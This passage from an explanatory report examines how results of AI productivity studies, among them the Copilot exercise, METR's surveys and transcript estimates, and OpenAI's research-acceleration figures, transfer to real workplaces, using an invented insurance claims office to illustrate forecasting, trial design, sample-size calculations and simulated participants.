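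The number of new apps rose in three of the four large marketplaces that the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks.

The GitHub estimates agree only loosely with the company experiments. Demirer and colleagues consider their autocomplete result consistent with those experiments, but they compare an increase in commits with an increase in pull requests. The estimated increase in commits is 36% in the GitHub records and 14% in the experiments, while the estimated increase in pull requests is 11% in the GitHub records and 26% in the experiments. The experiments' wide margins of error account for some of the difference, and developers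 may also use public projects differently from company code.

### Estimating the benefit without a trial

As fewer developers agree to work without AI, researchers have looked for other ways to measure its effect. In one METR study, an AI system read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR employees in January 2026 and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the employees had spent.

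METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. It checked the AI system's estimates against only 34 human estimates, and the two typically differed by a factor of two or three. The records also leave out work that people chose to do without Claude Code.

A deeper problem is task substitution, which means that people with AI attempt different tasks. Suppose a researcher spends one hour with an agent building a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand, but that the researcher would never have built without AI. If the dashboard is worth 90 minutes of the researcher's usual work, the hour produced 1.5 times as much value, not 10 times. In METR's check of one employee's work, tasks the person would not otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI.

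The answer therefore depends on which tasks are measured. An estimate based on tasks that people would have done anyway omits the work that AI has made worthwhile. One based on the tasks they do now includes that work, but values it at the full time it would take without AI. If people choose their tasks sensibly, the real gain in value should lie between the two results.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, around when METR's trial participants were working more slowly with it.

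The survey is weak evidence for the size of the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed sent a reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between the gains people believed they had made and the gains measured, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR could examine public work by two of the people who claimed gains of ten times or more, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

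Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a version of the transcript method to 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted pull request would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work estimated to take at least 24 hours without AI on 8.2% of their working days, up from 2.0% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day without AI, so the result is good evidence that AI changed what these people could produce. It is less useful for estimating an average gain, because about three-quarters of the days in the 2026 quarter fell below 12 hours and the method has the same problem with substituted tasks.

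AI companies also publish figures about their own staff. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but they also had more computing power. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

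In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company examined where agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

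An agent's success rate can help a manager estimate how much time delegating to it would save. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If a failed attempt is useless, delegating saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.9 hours on average at a 46% success rate. At a 25% success rate, it saves only a quarter of an hour, and would lose time if checking took an hour.

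### What the 2023 exercise could justify

From the Copilot exercise alone, someone in 2023 could have predicted with some confidence that similar freelancers would write small, self-contained programs faster with the same version of Copilot. The best estimate was that they would save a little over half their time, but the data were consistent with savings from a fifth to almost nine-tenths.

It was reasonable to forecast a smaller gain for developers doing normal work at a company than for those in the exercise. The exercise's result is equivalent to a correlation of about .37, a medium effect on Mitchell's scale, and 6% of medium laboratory effects changed sign in the field. Shrinking the 55.8% time saving by the average for studies of work (.14/.25) gives a forecast of about 31% less time per task. The later company result was 26% more pull requests, or about 21% less time per pull request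 if developers spend all their time on them, so the forecast would have had the right direction but overstated the gain.

The exercise did not involve a large codebase or developers who had maintained one for years. For developers like those in METR's study, it supported only a range of estimates that included both time saved and time lost. It did not support any estimate for software releases or for agents that did not yet exist.

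## Testing the prediction in the workplace

The claims office can test its forecast in three steps, each more expensive than the last. It first writes down what it expects, then repeats the experiment with its own staff, changing one feature at a time, and finally introduces the tool in randomised stages. The office can stop after any step that gives it enough information to decide.

### Writing the forecast down

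After seeing results, managers can easily persuade themselves that they expected them. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a trial how well its tasks represent the real ones. This practitioner also thought that registering expectations about real-world implications in advance would help people interpret the results.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) includes a template for reporting results that also works for forecasts. Aforecast for the office might read: "Among our 2,000 handlers, access to version 2.1 of the tool will raise the share of decisions that audits uphold by 3 points over three months, compared with today's software. The range is −3.7 to 9.7 points."

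The office should also write down which results would refute the forecast. Few would, because the forecast's range is so wide. If a field trial has a margin of error of 2.1 points and the forecast has a margin of 6.7, the difference between them has a margin of √(6.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 7 points. Only a measured loss of more than 4 points or a gain of more than 10 would contradict the forecast.

Predictions about intermediate steps are easier to refute. If participants adopted the AI's answer in half the cases, the office could predict that handlers will adopt it on 40% to 60% of claims. The software can log the adoption rate in the first week, and if it is only 15%, the office will know something is wrong months before the auditors finish. The guidelines recommend listing such failures in advance, with a way to detect each one. For example, staff may not use the tool, may pass on its errors or may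 put in less effort.

The office also needs to decide beforehand on the smallest gain that would justify the licence fee, because a large trial can find a statistically significant gain that is too small to cover it.

### Changing one feature at a time

A bridging study turns the toy experiment into the real job in stages, so that the office can see where the effect changes. In this invented example, each row changes one thing:

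| Who decides | Cases | What a mistake costs them | Gain from AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Test cases | A few cents | 8 points |
| Office handlers | Test cases | A few cents | 3 points |
| Office handlers | Closed claims from the office | A few cents | 1 point |
| Office handlers | Closed claims from the office | A worse performance review | 5 points |

The overall fall from 8 to 5 points combines changes that partly cancel out. Switching to real staff removed 5 points, real claims removed another 2, and real stakes added 4. The first change left 3 points, which matches the forecast and supports the correction for experience. With closed claims, mistakes in the study harm no customer, and the outcomes are known without waiting for an audit.

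The order of the changes can affect the conclusion. Suppose another group of handlers works on test cases with real stakes and gains 4 points. Switching to real claims then lowers the gain from 3 points to 1 when the stakes are low, but raises it from 4 points to 5 when the stakes are real. Perhaps handlers check advice on complicated claims only when they have a reason to. The office can detect this difference only by running all four combinations of cases and stakes.

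Comparing two gains also takes more people than measuring one. If each gain comes from a separate group, the office needs about four times as many handlers in total to estimate the difference as precisely as a single gain. It needs fewer if the same handlers work on both kinds of cases, in random order. The random order prevents practice from distorting the comparison, as practice may have done in the later fraud study.

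An experiment is easier to repeat if the researchers share it in a form that others can run. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes an online platform where one configuration file defines a whole experiment with people and AI agents, including the pages, randomisation, chat and timers. An office with such a file could change the cases and keep the rest the same. But if the AI provider has changed the model since the original study, the same file will produce a different treatment.

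### Choosing what to randomise

Most companies can't give a new tool to everybody at once. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that phased roll-outs are a neglected opportunity for research, because companies often introduce tools in phases anyway. If the company chooses at random who goes first, instead of letting managers pick their keenest staff, the roll-out becomes a field experiment at little extra cost.

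The office can randomise people, cases, teams or start dates:

| What chance decides | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Which people get the tool | Each handler works with or without it throughout, so habits can develop | Handlers may share the AI's answers or delay one another's claims |
| Which cases come with advice | Each handler provides both sides of the comparison, so the office needs the fewest people | Habits develop only partway, and advice on one claim may affect the next |
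| Which teams get the tool | Colleagues can share tips without spoiling the comparison | The office needs more people |
| When each person or team starts | Everybody gets the tool eventually, which makes the trial easier to accept | The comparison ends when the last group starts |

Randomising cases suits a small change, such as a new layout for advice that handlers already use. For a new tool, the office should normally randomise people, or teams if colleagues work closely together. It can combine random start dates with either, provided the last group waits long enough for habits to settle.

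Separating the immediate effect from habituation and changes in skill requires a more elaborate schedule. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start at random dates and others lose it at random dates. A trial with five periods has ten such patterns. If 20 handlers were divided equally among them, two would always have the tool and two would never have it, and only those four could show its overall effect in the last period. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest considering the simpler design, in which each person always or never has the tool, when few people can take part.

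### How many handlers a trial needs

Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. If handlers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points and half of them get the tool, the number needed is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² = 784 handlers.

Randomising teams requires more because teammates resemble one another. They share a supervisor and often the same kinds of claims, so a tenth handler from one team adds less information than a handler from a new team. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

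1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in accuracy that lies between teams. With teams of 10 and ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the office needs about 1,490 handlers. If it randomised whole branches of 50 people with the same ρ, it would need about 4,600, more than twice its staff.

Data from past audits can reduce these sample sizes. If a handler's accuracy before the trial correlates at 0.7 with their accuracy during it, adjusting for the earlier figure removes about half the variation. The individually randomised trial then needs about 400 handlers instead of 784.

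For new claims about AI, the 2026 guidelines lower the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which raises the number of handlers needed from 784 to about 1,330. The stated reason is the risk that early false positives will set a bad precedent for the field. An office that can cancel its licence after a month risks less and could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. The office's forecast of 3 points is 0.2 standard deviations. A trial planned for an effect of 0.3 at the stricter threshold would include about 590 people and detect a true 3-point gain only about a third of the time, so the office should base the trial's size on its own forecast.

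### Changing models, contaminated controls and future users

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 human uplift studies. Seven of the studies assessed worst-case misuse, such as helping an attacker. The median study had 110 participants. In the office, a trial of that size could reliably detect an 8-point gain but would usually miss a 3-point gain.

Models can change during a study. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewees wanted providers to label every version and keep it available until a study ends. If an update reaches everybody at the same time, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. An office may want to know that effect if it is buying a subscription that the vendor will keep updating.

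People in the control group can also use AI secretly. One practitioner pointed out that patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug themselves, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Raising the stakes makes a study more realistic but also gives people a stronger reason to cheat. If 20% of the office's comparison group used AI secretly and gained as much as the official users, a true gain of 3 points would be measured as 2.4, and the trial would need 1,225 handlers instead of 784. Practitioners suggested monitoring use, blocking websites, lending restricted laptops and letting participants admit to cheating without penalty.

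The office's staff will probably get better at using AI after the trial. One practitioner expected complete beginners to show little benefit at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. The proposed remedies are to measure experience with AI before randomising, balance the groups on it, and offer training. The office could train a random half of the handlers who get the tool. If the trained handlers gain 5 points and the untrained ones 2, the 5-point gain is a better guide to next year's results, although a short course can't reproduce the effect of a year of practice.

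For safety decisions, missing a benefit can be more dangerous than overstating one. A misuse study has to focus on a few routes that an attacker might take, and finding no uplift on those routes doesn't rule out uplift on others. Researchers usually can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. Their evidence is limited because only one interviewee worked at an AI company and the study did not test the remedies it suggests.

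The 33 guidelines turn many of these suggestions into a checklist. They recommend that researchers record who actually used AI, report harms such as lost skills, and treat the average effect of being offered the tool as the main result. They also recommend giving the control group an identical screen with the AI features turned off, to isolate the AI's effect. An office choosing between a new product and its current software should compare those two, because it would be paying for the new product's better screen as well as its AI. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

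### Planning for transfer from the start

Researchers can make a result easier to transfer by deliberately varying the conditions that are likely to differ in other workplaces. Egami and Hartman (2023) call this purposive variation in *Elements of External Validity*. An insurer could run its trial in four branches, two with mostly novices and two with mostly experienced staff, and include both simple and complex claims in each. If AI advice helps in every combination of staff experience and claim complexity, a fifth branch has better reason to expect a gain than it would after a larger trial in one branch.

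Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, propose a more ambitious version called integrative experiment design. Researchers list every feature that might matter, which defines a space of possible experiments. They then run a sample of those experiments, fit a model that predicts the results of the rest, and test it on experiments that weren't used to fit it. The space grows quickly, since the five background variables in the office's diagram, with two values each, give 32 possible experiments, and 20 such variables give more than a million.

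In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran such a programme with 7,100 people from online platforms. In public goods games, players decide how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits the whole group. In some versions, they can also pay to take money from players who contribute too little. The researchers ran 360 versions of the game, varying 14 features that included group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk.

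In the first set of experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give. Its effect on the group's earnings, after the cost of punishing, varied much more. In 20 new experiments, each repeated 8 to 12 times, the option lowered the researchers' measure of earnings by as much as 44% and raised it by as much as 29%. A researcher who had run only one version could have concluded that punishment helps groups or that it harms them. The model predicted the new results better than laypeople or experts did.

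Many of the features also interacted. Longer games made punishment more effective, but the size of this effect depended on whether players could talk. Researchers who changed only the length would have missed this. The study is good evidence that the approach can predict results in new games, but it did not test predictions about workplaces.

Critics have raised several objections to integrative design, many of which Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) answered in *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature*:

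- The list may omit something important. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that researchers can extend it, for instance when two experiments with the same listed features keep giving different results.
- Sebastian Musslick and four co-authors warn that the approach may be "prematurely exploitative", because settling on a list too early could discourage researchers from inventing new kinds of experiment. The reply is again that the list can change, and that ordinary experiments also depend on early choices.
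- Human behaviour may depend on so many causes that no experiment predicts another. Almaatouq and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that their method would at least reveal it.
- Large programmes may concentrate power in rich institutions. The reply treats this as a separate question from the method's scientific merits, and suggests including researchers with competing views.

The most relevant objection for an employer comes from Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, who argue in *Representative design* that researchers already have a realistic alternative, which is to sample situations from the environment they want to understand. Almaatouq and colleagues agree that this makes sense for generalising to that environment, but they also want to study conditions that don't yet exist. The claims office mainly needs to know about its own work, so a random sample of its recent claims is more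 useful than an even spread over every imaginable claim. A vendor that sells to hundreds of different offices has more to gain from the integrative approach.

### Simulated staff

A language model can play the part of a claims handler and answer thousands of cases overnight. For the office to use its answers in place of a trial, the simulated gain must equal the real one:

E[Ỹ(1) − Ỹ(0)] = E[Y*(1) − Y*(0)],

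where Ỹ is a simulated handler's result and Y* a real handler's. The simulation can be wrong about accuracy and still satisfy this. If real handlers are right 69% of the time with advice and 66% without, a simulation that gives 75% and 72% still has the correct gain of 3 points. One that gives 75% and 66% triples it, even though it is exactly right about people without advice. Checking a simulation against the office's existing records therefore can't show whether it predicts the effect of a new tool.

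The tests so far have had mixed results. *From More to Better* reviews several. Language models reproduced some patterns in political surveys and economic experiments. Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of individual people, which predicted those people's answers better than chance but reproduced only some of the experimental effects. Wang and colleagues found that models can understate the differences within a demographic group. That would be a problem for the office, whose forecast depends on how much individual handlers' responses differ. Newer models may do better, but the office would need to check them on experiments whose results were not in their training data.

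An older test used simpler software in place of the fraud analysts. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, trained prediction models on 1,000 payments and gave the models the information the analysts had seen. In the simulation, as in the human study, none of the three explanation methods helped. This match is weak support, because two small studies can easily both fail to detect a difference. On individual payments, the simulation predicted the analysts' choices about as well as the original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

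The office can use results from a small trial to correct the simulation's forecast. Suppose the simulation predicts a gain of 6 points for the whole staff and 6.5 points for the 100 handlers in the trial, but the measured gain in the trial is 3.5. Subtracting the 3-point error gives a corrected forecast of 3 points for the whole staff. The correction relies on those 100 handlers being representative, and the forecast's margin of error has to include the uncertainty in their results.

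Simulated participants are already useful for piloting a study. One of Paskov's interviewees suggested using AI agents to find confusing instructions or loopholes before paying people to take part.

### Order of work and three verdicts

For a toy result and a particular office, the work can go in this order:

1. Describe the office's people, tool, outcome and context, and draw the selection diagram.
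2. If a formula exists and overlap holds, calculate the effect. Otherwise, calculate a range.
3. Write down the forecast, the result that would refute it and the smallest gain worth paying for.
4. Stop if the decision would be the same at both ends of a range that the office trusts.
5. Have a few dozen handlers try the toy task to find practical problems, then run the bridging study with enough people to measure the differences that matter.
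6. Draw lots for who gets the tool first, and keep a comparison group for at least three months.
7. Compare the result with the written forecast, and record any change to the tool or the plan.

The office can then reach one of three verdicts on the toy result:

| Verdict | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the number | The diagram gives a formula, the study included every kind of handler and claim, the tool and outcome match, and the decision is the same across the whole range | A trial of the same software at a similar insurer implies a gain of 2 to 5 points, and the licence pays for itself at 1 point |
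| Use only the sign | The effect had the same sign across varied people, tasks and settings, including some like the office's, but its size depends on something that nobody measured | Advice helped novices in all four branches, by between 2 and 12 points, and the office wants to know whether it would help a new team of novices |
| Do not use the result | The tool or outcome differs in a way the office can't correct for, much of the work had no counterpart in the study, or the range includes both a worthwhile gain and real harm | The online experiment implies anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 9.7 |

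The office's original forecast falls in the last row. The experiment gives the office a reason to run a trial, but doesn't justify buying the software for all 2,000 handlers. The trial would need about 400 handlers if past audits are a good guide to their accuracy.
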